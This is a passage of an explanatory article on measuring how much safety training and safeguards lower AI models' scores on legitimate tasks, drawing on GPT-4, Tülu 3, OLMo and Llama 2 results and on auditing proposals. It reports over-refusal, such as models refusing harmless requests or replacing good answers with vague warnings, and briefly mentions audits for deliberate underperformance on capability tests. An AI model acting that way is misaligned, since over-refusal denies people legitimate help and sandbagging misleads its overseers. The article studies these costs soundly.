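# Measuring what safety training costs a proprietary AI model when its base model is not available

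## What safety training can cost, and why the base model matters

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these networks into products that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Before release, developers also train the model to refuse requests they consider dangerous, such as requests for help making a biological weapon. This training can also make the model worse at harmless tasks. For example, it may refuse a harmless chemistry question or answer it more vaguely than it would have without the training.

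The simplest way to measure that loss is to test the model before and after safety training and subtract one score from the other. But many of the strongest models are proprietary, which means that the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves) and sells access only to the finished product. Outsiders therefore can't test the model as it was before safety training. Access to the base model, which is the network before it was trained to act as an assistant, would help less than one might expect.

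### Four stages from raw text to product

Development starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The result is the base model (B). It has learned a lot but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions instead of answering, because many web pages do.

All training after that point is post-training. It includes instruction following, practice at reasoning, and preference training, which teaches the model to give answers that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version at OpenAI. Hired contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict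 the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained GPT-3 further to produce outputs that the second model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or limit its answers to them. Like the rest of post-training, it changes the weights. For measurement, it helps to picture the developer doing safety training last. The helpful-only model, P, has the usual post-training with the safety training left out or removed. Adding safety training to P produces the safety-trained model, W.

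In the fourth stage, the developer adds safeguards around the model without changing its weights. Examples include classifiers that scan requests and answers for dangerous content and block or reroute what they catch. Sometimes a blocked request goes to a second, usually weaker, model that answers instead, which is called fallback. Anthropic describes a case in its June 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5, where one safeguard passes requests to a model from the company's Opus line. The safety-trained model and its safeguards together make up the deployed product, D. Outsiders can normally test only D when the model is proprietary.

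Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing report the company published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, mentions all of these pieces. It describes pretraining, post-training, and a helpful-only version made during the process. The two products have the same weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has stricter safeguards, some of which are relaxed in Mythos 5.1, which is available to vetted users. Anthropic says Fable's classifiers will continue to block some benign uses.

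Real development does not always follow the four steps. A developer may mix safety examples in with the other post-training data, in which case P has to come from a separate training run because the released model never passed through that stage. Safety training can also begin during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared models that received such interventions at different points and found that those that received them earlier complied more often with benign everyday requests. A developer who works this way has no base model in the strict sense, because the network has already had some training in refusal when pretraining ends.

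### The cost as a difference of scores

Let each letter also stand for a score on some test made up of legitimate tasks. Three differences matter:

- **Safety-training cost:** P − W, the helpful-only model's score minus the safety-trained model's.
- **Safeguard cost:** W − D, the further points lost to classifiers and fallback.
- **Base comparison:** B − W, the figure people often quote.

The base comparison contains the cost, but something else as well:

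B − W = (P − W) − (P − B)

In words, it equals the safety-training cost minus whatever the rest of post-training added. An invented example shows how badly that can mislead.

| Version | Invented score |
|---|---|
| B, base model | 60 |
| P, helpful-only model | 75 |
| W, safety-trained model | 73 |
| D, deployed product | 70 |

Here B − W is −13, so the model seems to have gained 13 points from its training. Safety training lowered the score by 2 points, but instruction following and the rest of post-training raised it by 15, so a careless reader could conclude that safety did not lower the score at all. The safeguards lowered it by another 3. An outsider who somehow got hold of the base model would be a little worse off still, because they could compare it only with D, and that comparison shows a gain of 10.

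The error can also go in the other direction. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT did worse than the GPT-3 model it started from on some public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense inference and French-to-English translation. They removed much of this loss by mixing in updates that kept the model good at predicting its original pretraining text, and contractors liked the outputs just as well. But on requests that customers actually sent, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of equal size about 85 percent of the time. The training rewarded helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness together, so neither result shows how much of the change, if any, came from the safety part.

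If anything, the base comparison has become less informative since. Gains in ability increasingly come from post-training, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 as summarized in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, and the more that post-training adds, the more it can hide. Yet the base comparison is still in use as a definition. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the loss as

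Δ = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is the score on a general test suite, θ_pre the weights after pretraining and θ_safe the weights after safety training. That is B − W. Their own experiments, sensibly, do something different: they start from open models that had already been through their developers' post-training and add safety training on top. What they measure is therefore closer to P − W than what they define.

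Comparing the released model with a helpful-only version would show how much safety training lowers its scores, provided that the two differ only in that training. A published base model would not be enough, because it also lacks the rest of the post-training. Developers do build helpful-only versions, for instance to find out what a model could do if misused, but generally only they can run the comparison. Even with both models, the test needs many questions. With 1,000 questions and independent runs, the standard error of the difference between scores of 75% and 73% is about 2 points, as large as the difference itself. Giving both models the same questions and comparing the results item by item usually reduces this error.

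### Refusals and worse answers

The safety-training cost is the sum of refusal loss, which comes from legitimate requests the model declines, and answer-quality loss, which comes from worse answers to the requests it doesn't decline. Suppose the test in the example has 100 tasks and the helpful-only model solves 75. If the safety-trained model refuses one of those 75, answers another incorrectly, and otherwise performs the same, the cost is 2 points, with one point from each kind of loss.

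This sum should include only legitimate tasks. A model that will no longer explain how to make a nerve agent has also lost something, but the developer intended that loss. Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, is an unintended loss. For example, a model might lecture a nurse who asks about a fatal dose, or refuse a programmer's question about "killing" a process. Many requests are harder to classify. Looking for a weakness in software is the same work whether one wants to repair it or break in, so whoever writes the test has to decide whether that task counts as legitimate. The measured loss depends partly on that decision.

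Refusal loss is much easier to see from outside than a decline in the quality of answers. An outsider who knows that a request was harmless can count a refusal without having any other version of the model, although strictly the refusal is a loss only if the helpful-only model would have done the task. Developers see it too. Google reports in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that its Gemini 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 generation but refused a wide variety of benign requests, and that it trained the next generation to do so less. When safety training makes an answer worse, nothing in the text distinguishes it from an answer that is mediocre for some other reason. An outsider could detect the loss only by comparing the answer with the helpful-only model's attempt at the same question.

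Newer methods of safety training may make the loss harder to measure. Older methods taught the model to comply or to refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that aims for the most useful answer within safety limits, so a risky question might get general information, a caution and a safer alternative. Compared with a model trained to refuse, the new model was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes and about as safe on others, and its safe answers were more helpful on all types of request. This is better for users, but it makes refusal counts harder to interpret, because someone with a good reason to ask may now get a partial answer instead of a refusal. The count falls, but some of the remaining loss is in answer quality, where outsiders can hardly see it.

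In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) offers a theory of why worse answers might cluster in certain subjects. It assumes that a model represents safety and each of its abilities as directions in its internal space. The rate at which safety training reduces an ability is then the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. At 90 degrees the rate is zero, so the model can become safer without losing any of that ability; at 60 degrees it is 0.25. If the theory is right, an average over many subjects could hide a large loss in one of them. Young says that existing experiments are consistent with the theory but are not evidence for it. Computing the angles also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders lack.

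### The "alignment tax", and who wants to know it

The literature usually calls this cost the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. Alignment is the broader project of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the phrase originally had a broader meaning too. It was in use by 2019, when the researcher Paul Christiano (2019) shared a talk containing it in the post *AI alignment landscape*. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, explained it as "extra technical cost for safety". The idea goes back at least to February 2017, when Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that aligning an advanced AI would add significant development time, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax*. The worry then was that a careful project would lose out to a careless one, not that benchmark scores would fall. According to the entry, Christiano's two remedies were to get people to pay the tax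 or to reduce it.

Researchers began measuring the alignment tax a little later. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested whether aligned models would be weaker than raw ones. Their only intervention was a long prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. This made the test unusually clean, because removing the prompt restored the original model. On two sets of Python programming problems, the small models did worse with the prompt, while the two largest did better. On a language test called Lambada, models of every size did slightly worse. The paper presents these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". Three months later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to the regressions in InstructGPT, and since then it has most often referred to before-and-after benchmark scores.

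*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates performance taxes (the aligned model does worse than an unaligned baseline), development taxes (researchers' time, computing and pay for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the delay between a pretrained model and a releasable one). Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment team during the InstructGPT work, guessed that InstructGPT's development tax was 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. He put the delay at about nine months and estimated that three months would be enough for later models.

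The safety-training cost is a performance tax, which Leike suggests expressing as the extra computing needed to recover the lost performance. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 percent, but it should be 30, because the other nine tenths still take one answer each and the total is 1.3 times the original computing. His baseline is the pretrained model, so he runs into the problem of the base comparison, which he notices. He writes that customers prefer the trained model so strongly that the tax on usability is well below zero, but this figure leaves out content restrictions and refusals of legitimate requests, which may add a tax of their own.

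Buyers want the number because a weaker model is worth less to them. Strictly, D is the loss a buyer bears, but its breakdown also matters. A hospital or security firm that qualifies for looser safeguards can recover some of the safeguard cost, but not the safety-training cost, which is in the weights. Competitors care because customers can switch. Leike thought even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily change suppliers. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he grants that the products differed in other ways.

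The same argument gives regulators a reason to want the tax measured. Leike claims that companies in a competitive market cannot accept a significant tax unless someone enforces the same standard on all of them. Such a standard would remove most of the competitive disadvantage, but users would still get lower quality, so a regulator would want to know how large the loss is before imposing one. It would also want a figure it can check, since a company that opposes the rule has a reason to exaggerate the loss, and a company advertising its safety record has a reason to deny it.

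## GPT-4 and after: comparisons only the developer can make

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published exam scores for the base model and for the same model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the ranking-based training described above for InstructGPT. The scores are in an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

### Twenty-eight exams, before and after

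OpenAI used multiple-choice questions from 28 exams and exam sections written for people. The exams include the LSAT for law-school applicants, the Advanced Placement (AP) exams that American high-school students take for college credit, a self-assessment for doctors, and three levels of wine-theory exams for sommeliers. Each prompt began with solved questions from a similar exam, with explanations. The model then wrote its own explanation and chose a letter. The solved questions matter because a base model may not answer at all without a pattern to continue.

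GPT-4's base model averaged 73.7 percent across the exams, and the RLHF model averaged 74.0. OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially change what the base model can do. Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average, with 13 rising and 15 falling.

| Exam | Questions | Base (%) | After RLHF (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0 | 76.7 | −13.3 |
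| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7 | 57.8 | −8.9 |
| Medical self-assessment | 1,080 | 77.9 | 74.7 | −3.2 |
| LSAT | 100 | 67.0 | 72.0 | +5.0 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics) | 25 | 20.0 | 32.0 | +12.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3 | 71.7 | +13.4 |
| Average of all 28 | | 73.7 | 74.0 | +0.3 |

Most of these exams are too short to show that RLHF made GPT-4 worse at economics or better at chemistry. The drop in microeconomics is four questions, from 27 right answers to 23. If the two runs are independent, none of the 28 changes is as large as two standard errors. The medical questions come closest, and safety training could plausibly harm performance in medicine. But scores on the three sommelier exams rose by 1.7 to 3.0 points, and there is no obvious reason for safety training to affect knowledge of wine.

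The technical report also suggests how much a score can vary when the model and questions stay the same. On the 55 AP English Literature questions, which include no images, OpenAI reports that the trained model scored 69.1 percent in this comparison and 72.7 percent in a separate check for leaked exam questions. The scores probably differ because the model writes its explanations with some randomness, which can change its answers from one run to the next.

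OpenAI's average gives every exam equal weight, so 25 mathematics questions count as much as 1,080 medical ones. If every question counts equally instead, the RLHF model's gain of 0.3 points becomes a loss of 0.2, or about 7 fewer correct answers out of 3,338. The standard error of that difference is roughly 1 point, again assuming independent runs, so it would be hard to rule out a real loss of 2 points, the same as the loss from safety training in the invented example above. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by comparing the two versions question by question, but it published only the totals.

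### What the exam scores leave out

Even a perfectly precise result would be the base comparison, B − W, which combines the effect of safety training with the effects of other training. For the safety part, OpenAI added safety prompts to the RLHF data and had GPT-4 use a rubric to classify each answer, for example as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing requests known to be safe. Gains from the rest of the training could hide any loss caused by this part.

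The solved questions in the prompt probably give the base model much of what it would have learned from training to follow instructions, so B should be somewhat closer to the helpful-only score P on these exams than on most tests. But OpenAI did not test a helpful-only version alongside the other two, so the remaining gap between B and P is unknown.

Exams are also a poor way to measure refusals, because hardly anything in AP Microeconomics would lead a cautious model to refuse. OpenAI warns that after RLHF a model may refuse innocuous requests or hedge excessively, and it gives an example of a change in usefulness that no exam score would measure. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 refused and pointed out that smoking is harmful. The later version gave a short warning and then suggested discount shops and duty-free.

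OpenAI reasonably left out the written-answer sections, because it posed those questions as plain instructions, which would have favored the version trained to follow instructions. But this is a large omission, since most use of these models is closer to writing an essay than to taking a multiple-choice test. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors classified 46 percent of requests from OpenAI's customers as open-ended text generation and 12 percent as open question answering.

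Whether safety training appears to help or hurt can even depend on the test. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, and RLHF improved it a great deal. GPT-4's published scores on standard academic benchmarks, including 86.4 percent on the 57-subject test MMLU, are for the base model. An outsider could run the released model on MMLU and subtract its score from the base model's, but a difference in prompts could easily hide a loss of a point or two.

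### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

OpenAI did find one clear loss. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80 percent, about 80 percent of them are correct. To measure calibration on part of MMLU, OpenAI took the probability the model assigned to each of the letters A to D, grouped the answers by probability, and plotted the share of correct answers in each group. The base model was highly calibrated, but OpenAI reported that post-training hurt calibration "significantly".

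A model can become less calibrated without becoming less accurate. Suppose two models each answer 74 of 100 questions correctly. One assigns high probabilities to the answers most likely to be correct and low probabilities to its guesses, while the other assigns 95 percent to every answer. A hospital that wants a doctor to check the uncertain answers can use only the first model. A test therefore detects calibration lost in safety training only if it scores confidence as well as answers, and few tests do.

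OpenAI compared GPT-4's calibration only before and after the whole of post-training, so the comparison can't show whether safety training caused any of the loss. Experiments on open models give mixed results even for RLHF as a whole. In *SuperHF* (2023), RLHF slightly improved calibration when it started from LLaMA, an open base model from Meta, with the squared calibration error falling from 0.021 to 0.016. It made calibration worse when it started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. An alternative training method improved calibration from both starting points. GPT-4's loss may therefore come from its particular training recipe, and other models trained with human feedback won't necessarily have the same loss.

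### Earlier comparisons at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's partial cure for InstructGPT's benchmark losses, a year before GPT-4, worked by changing what the training maximizes. In simplified form, the new objective is

J = R + γL

where R is the average reward from the model that predicts human rankings, L is the average log-probability the language model gives to its original pretraining text, and γ sets how much L counts. With γ at zero this is ordinary RLHF, and the model can drift as far from its old abilities as the reward allows. A positive γ penalizes that drift. The size of the tax thus depends on how carefully the developer trains, which makes it risky to carry a figure from one company's model over to another's.

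InstructGPT's losses came from training it to produce responses that raters preferred, so they are weak evidence of how safety training affects performance. Ouyang and colleagues listed harmlessness among their aims, but *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) notes that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training as such.

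Outsiders could sometimes measure base scores themselves. At the time of the InstructGPT work, OpenAI's API, the interface through which programmers send requests to its models, offered both regular GPT-3 models and early InstructGPT versions, so a customer could put the same questions to both. This would still have been a comparison with a base model, and the result would have depended heavily on the prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few examples to imitate, the rate at which contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 fell from 85 percent to 71 percent, which means that part of InstructGPT's apparent advantage came from poor prompting of the base model.

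Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, did include harmlessness training, and they tested models of many sizes. Averaged over seven language benchmarks, the small models got worse. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed level when it did. This pattern suggests that RLHF mostly taught the large models to recognize what kind of answer a question calls for, which a few examples can also show them. GPT-4 was tested with prompts full of solved questions, so its flat average fits this explanation well. RLHF also improved the programming scores of models that Anthropic had first trained on code.

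The authors warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones, a risk for anyone using a small open model as a stand-in for a proprietary one. The training method may matter as well. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares ways of training a base model in mathematics and tests the resulting models on six benchmarks outside mathematics. Training on sample answers lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it essentially unchanged. The study did not involve safety training, but its results suggest that a stand-in trained to refuse by copying sample refusals could lose more capability than a product trained through reinforcement learning.

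### Can the tax be negative?

Bai and colleagues called the gains their large models made from training on human feedback "alignment bonuses", and saw little reason to deploy a model without such training. Some alignment researchers have since argued that the alignment tax can be negative. Human feedback made models less toxic, less willing to help with crimes and far more useful, and companies adopted it because customers wanted the result. GPT-4 is both safer and more helpful than its base model. On this view, at least one important safety technique has improved the product, contrary to the old worry that a careful developer must accept a weaker one.

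This claim is right about base models, and it answers one real concern, since no company will gain an edge by selling a raw text predictor. But a company that wants to cut corners on safety can instead keep all the training that makes the model helpful and skip the part that makes it refuse. The tax that matters for competition is measured against that product.

Critics of the negative-tax argument make the same point with a thought experiment in which the developer tells its raters to reward only helpful answers and ignore harm. There is little reason to expect the model to become less capable, and users who now run into needless refusals would probably like it better. Those refusals make the model less useful to them, however much the rest of the training helped. Safety training could still improve the model by itself, for example if learning to judge risky questions made it read all questions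 more carefully, but we can't determine this by comparing the model with its base model.

### Helpful-only against final

In 2022, Anthropic compared models trained with and without harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues collected two sets of data. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with writing, questions and plans and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke it into harmful behavior and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic trained some models on the helpfulness data alone and others on both sets, then had crowdworkers compare them. The helpful-only models were far easier to provoke. Bai and colleagues describe the models trained on both sets as "both very helpful and much less harmful", but they also report a measurable tension between the two aims.

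This comes close to measuring P − W, and it is much better evidence about safety training than the GPT-4 exams. Its main weakness is that it measures crowdworkers' preferences, which can't be converted into a number of tasks lost and don't separate refusals from weaker answers. The authors also acknowledge that collecting data by picking the worse reply at each turn explores bad behavior thoroughly but is probably not ideal for teaching good behavior. Any loss measured on these models would partly reflect that choice.

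Published scores for GPT-4 include nothing equivalent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* compares an early version of GPT-4 with a later one instead of with the base model. But the early version is not a helpful-only baseline, because it already refuses to discuss cigarettes in the examples of early and late behavior that OpenAI prints in the technical report.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes an automated audit of a "helpful-only evaluation target", in a part about whether the model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. But unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, the card's benchmark scores come from the final version of the model, tested either without the new safeguards, as Mythos 5, or with them, as Fable 5. The Mythos 5 scores measure capabilities after safety training, though Anthropic describes that setting as reflecting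 the model's underlying capabilities. Subtracting Fable 5's score from Mythos 5's therefore shows how much the safeguards lower the score, but P − W remains unknown.

To get P − W, a developer would run the helpful-only version on the same legitimate tasks. The June card already covers organic chemistry, bioinformatics and troubleshooting of laboratory protocols. These are useful subjects close to the ones safety training restricts, so a loss is more likely to show up there than in wine theory, for example. The developer could not use scores from dangerous-capability tests instead, because it intends the losses on those tests.

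The developer would also have to explain how it made the helpful-only version. If it trained a second model without the safety data, some of the difference between the two models may be due to chance. If it took the finished model and trained the refusals out of it, that extra training could damage other abilities, which would make P too low and understate the loss from safety training.

### What an auditor would need

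An independent auditor with the right access could run the same test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four "AI Assurance Levels" for inspections of leading AI companies. The audits they propose cover safety and security risks and don't include lost usefulness, but much of the access they describe would also help auditors measure it. They argue that auditors sometimes need systems other than the one the company sells, such as helpful-only models, which show the worst that could happen if the guardrails fail.

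| Level | Access that bears on the cost | Rough price | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions; output probabilities; classifiers on or off | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Removal of all mitigations; samples of training logs and data | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Weights of all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
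| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The first level is enough to calculate both differences. The auditor can find W − D by testing the model with the classifiers off and then on, at least where no other safeguard interferes. If the company also supplies a helpful-only model, the auditor can find P − W with the same questions. The company has to supply that model because an auditor can't switch off safety training the way they can a classifier. With output probabilities, the auditor could also repeat OpenAI's calibration test.

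Trust is harder to establish. At the first level, auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them, so they would have to trust that the model labeled helpful-only really is. A company could hide the cost of safety training by supplying a carelessly made helpful-only model, or exaggerate it by comparing a well-tuned helpful-only model with a poorly made safety-trained one. At the second level, auditors can inspect samples of the training records, rerun some of the company's tests, and use statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the one customers get. These checks would catch carelessness and selective reporting, and probably a poorly made safety-trained model substituted for the one customers use. They would not reliably catch deliberate fraud, which Brundage and colleagues leave for the higher levels to detect.

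Companies have reasons to hesitate before giving auditors a helpful-only model, since thieves and terrorists would want one. Brundage and colleagues propose secure test environments where auditors can question a model but not copy it, and where the company can't see the questions and train for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have tried such an arrangement with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but so far only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

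## Tülu 3 and OLMo 3: open models trained with and without safety data

Outsiders can build a helpful-only version of some open models. Many companies publish a model's weights but keep the training data private. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which introduces the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models, explains that fully open developers also release the data, training code and recipe. A researcher can delete the safety examples from that data, repeat the training and compare the two models. This gives P − W for an open stand-in, but the proprietary model may behave differently.

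### Tülu 3 without its safety data

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment at the Allen Institute. Tülu 3 is a post-training recipe that starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate sample answers. The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of answers so that it favors the better one. The last stage is reinforcement learning on math problems and precise instructions, where a program checks each answer and rewards only correct ones. The institute published the model after every stage, along with the data.

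The SFT data contains 939,344 examples. About 12 percent of them (110,983) concern safety or other requests the model should not simply carry out. These include direct requests for harmful help, attempts to trick the model into giving it, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Lambert and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter (8B) model on all of the data and another on everything except the safety examples.

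| Test | Without safety data (P) | With safety data (W) | Cost (P − W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 62.0 | 62.1 | −0.1 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 45.5 | 46.8 | −1.3 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 29.5 | 29.3 | +0.2 |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 68.3 | 67.9 | +0.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.5 | 86.2 | −1.7 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter checks) | 79.6 | 81.4 | −1.8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 76.9 | 76.2 | +0.7 |
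| DROP (reading comprehension) | 59.4 | 61.3 | −1.9 |
| MATH (competition math) | 32.6 | 31.5 | +1.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 71.0 | 72.8 | −1.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (everyday requests) | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| **Average of these 11** | **56.5** | **57.1** | **−0.6** |
| Safety tests | 74.7 | 93.1 | not a cost |

A negative cost means the model with safety data did better. Lambert and colleagues conclude that safety is largely independent of general performance. Their published averages, 58.0 without safety data and 60.1 with it, make the benefit look bigger, but those averages include the safety score as a twelfth test. About three-quarters of the difference comes from that score.

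Even the benefit of 0.6 points is probably a slight overestimate. Lambert and colleagues trained the full 8B model five times, changing only the random seed, and kept the best run as their final SFT model, but they report only one run without safety data. Still, the five averages ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1, so a hidden loss of 2 points on these tests seems unlikely. The experiment can also detect a large loss. When Lambert and colleagues removed the math data instead, the GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1.

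The same experiment would be harder to interpret on the 70B model. Three full runs of that model had average scores from 70.0 to 72.6, so a comparison of one run with safety data and one without could easily show a 2-point drop by chance.

The bigger problem is that the model without safety data wasn't helpful-only. It scored 74.7 on safety, close to the 75.2 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model from the same base. It probably learned to refuse from the rest of its training data, which includes 100,000 conversations with GPT-4 and many answers written by GPT-4o. The experiment therefore measures how much performance a fairly cautious model loses when it is made much more cautious. A model trained on no refusals might score differently.

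Like the GPT-4 exams, these tests contain few questions a model might refuse, so the result mostly reflects answer quality. The loss from refusals depends partly on how developers write the safety data. Lambert and colleagues found that including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones helped prevent over-refusal. Someone who built a stand-in using safety data with only harmful requests could therefore measure a larger loss.

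### Adding safety data to OLMo

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports two more comparisons, which the institute made while choosing training data for OLMo 3. OLMo 3 comes in two main kinds. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. For each kind, the researchers trained an OLMo 2 model on a starting mix of 100,000 examples, and other models on the same mix plus up to 100,000 examples from one category, such as math, chat or safety.

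Adding safety data to the Think mix raised the average of nine tests from 39.2 to 40.9, while adding it to the Instruct mix lowered the average of eight tests from 29.0 to 27.0. These averages don't establish that safety training helps reasoning models and harms ordinary ones, because the individual scores suggest other explanations.

Almost all of the gain in the Think comparison comes from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 19 to 33. The average of the other eight tests rose by about a quarter of a point. The starting mix was drawn from math, programming and science problems, so the model had seen little ordinary conversation. Adding everyday chat data raised the AlpacaEval score to 38.5, and adding multilingual data raised it to 30.2. The safety examples probably helped because they were conversations.

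In the Instruct comparison, the biggest losses were on HumanEval, from 23.2 to 14.0, and IFEval, from 61.7 to 56.0. But adding examples of precise instruction following lowered HumanEval almost as much, to 14.6, and adding math examples lowered IFEval further, to 54.0. Much of the loss may therefore come from diluting the data that taught those skills. The researchers could have separated dilution from the effect of safety data by training a model with the same number of harmless conversations instead and using it as P. The starting mix may already have contained some safety examples, since it came from a general training mix for OLMo 2.

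The proportion of safety data in these comparisons was also unusually high. It could be as much as half of the training examples, compared with only about 4 percent of the final SFT data for Think and 5 percent for Instruct. Any harm from the safety examples should be smaller in the released models, unless a small amount of safety data is enough to cause most of it.

### What the training stages can't show

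The institute released versions of OLMo 3 from each stage of post-training, but comparing them may not isolate the effect of safety training. The table gives the scores of a 7B Instruct model and a 32B Think model at each stage, with the share of safety examples in the published data for that stage.

| Model and stage | Safety share of data | MMLU | MATH | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B, SFT | 5% | 67.1 | 65.1 | 89.5 |
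| Instruct 7B, DPO | 10% | 69.1 | 79.6 | 89.9 |
| Instruct 7B, reinforcement learning | None listed | 69.1 | 87.3 | 87.6 |
| Think 32B, SFT | 4% | 85.3 | 95.6 | 64.8 |
| Think 32B, DPO | 6% | 85.2 | 95.9 | 65.3 |
| Think 32B, reinforcement learning | None listed | 85.4 | 96.1 | 68.8 |
| Think 32B, longer reinforcement learning | None listed | 86.4 | 96.2 | 83.6 |

The Instruct model's MATH score rose by 22 points in the training stages after SFT. A change that large would hide a loss of 1 or 2 points from safety data. A comparison with the base model would also include the gains from SFT.

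Changes in the safety score also don't show where safety training happened. When Ettinger and colleagues extended the Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, its safety score rose by almost 15 points. This stage had the largest gain in safety, but its training data covers math, programming, precise instructions and general chat, with no safety category. The model may have become better at recognizing harmful requests, or the chat data may have rewarded cautious answers.

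*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks unsafe answers across twelve 7B versions of OLMo 3. On SORRY-Bench, a test of requests that a model should refuse, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time. For Instruct, the rate was 3.0 percent after SFT, rose during DPO and ended at 3.9 percent. The base model's 39 percent is another reason not to use that model as P, because a good helpful-only model should comply with most of these requests, while a base model may answer with something irrelevant.

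### Llama 2: more safety data, step by step

Meta had varied the amount of safety data more systematically in *Llama 2* (2023). The company reports that it trained six versions of the model on the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, and added 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 percent of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. The version with no safety data serves as P, and the other five show how the drawbacks of safety training change with the amount of safety data.

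Meta scored the answers with two models trained to predict human judgments, one for safety and one for helpfulness. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score improved substantially, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Meta suggested that the model already had enough helpfulness data to prevent a decline. If so, the same safety examples might reduce helpfulness in a model trained on less of that data, as the OLMo results would suggest.

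False refusals did increase. Meta trained a classifier to detect them and ran it on two sets of legitimate requests. On the ordinary helpfulness test, the model trained on all of the safety data wrongly refused about 0.05 percent of requests. The rate was much higher on 210 requests that Meta had chosen because they sounded dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" candy recipe.

Both results can be true of the same model. If one answer in 2,000 changes from excellent to useless, the average helpfulness score barely moves. But a pharmacist or a security engineer may send the affected kind of request all day. To estimate the loss for those users, a researcher would need to weight their requests more heavily or test them separately.

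The average might also not show a decline in answer quality, because a model that predicts human preferences may give a high score to a confident but wrong answer. Meta found such a decline with another training method, in which it put a safety instruction before a request, had the model answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. On harmless requests, this could make the model less helpful and more likely to refuse. Even on adversarial requests, it sometimes replaced a good answer with vague warnings. Meta therefore used the method only on adversarial requests, and only where its safety model scored the new answer higher.

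### Losses that may have nothing to do with safety

Some of the best-known evidence for an alignment tax comes from an experiment without this kind of control. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, with human feedback and tracked its abilities during training. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Common sense improved at first and then declined, so whether training helped or hurt that ability depended on when it stopped.

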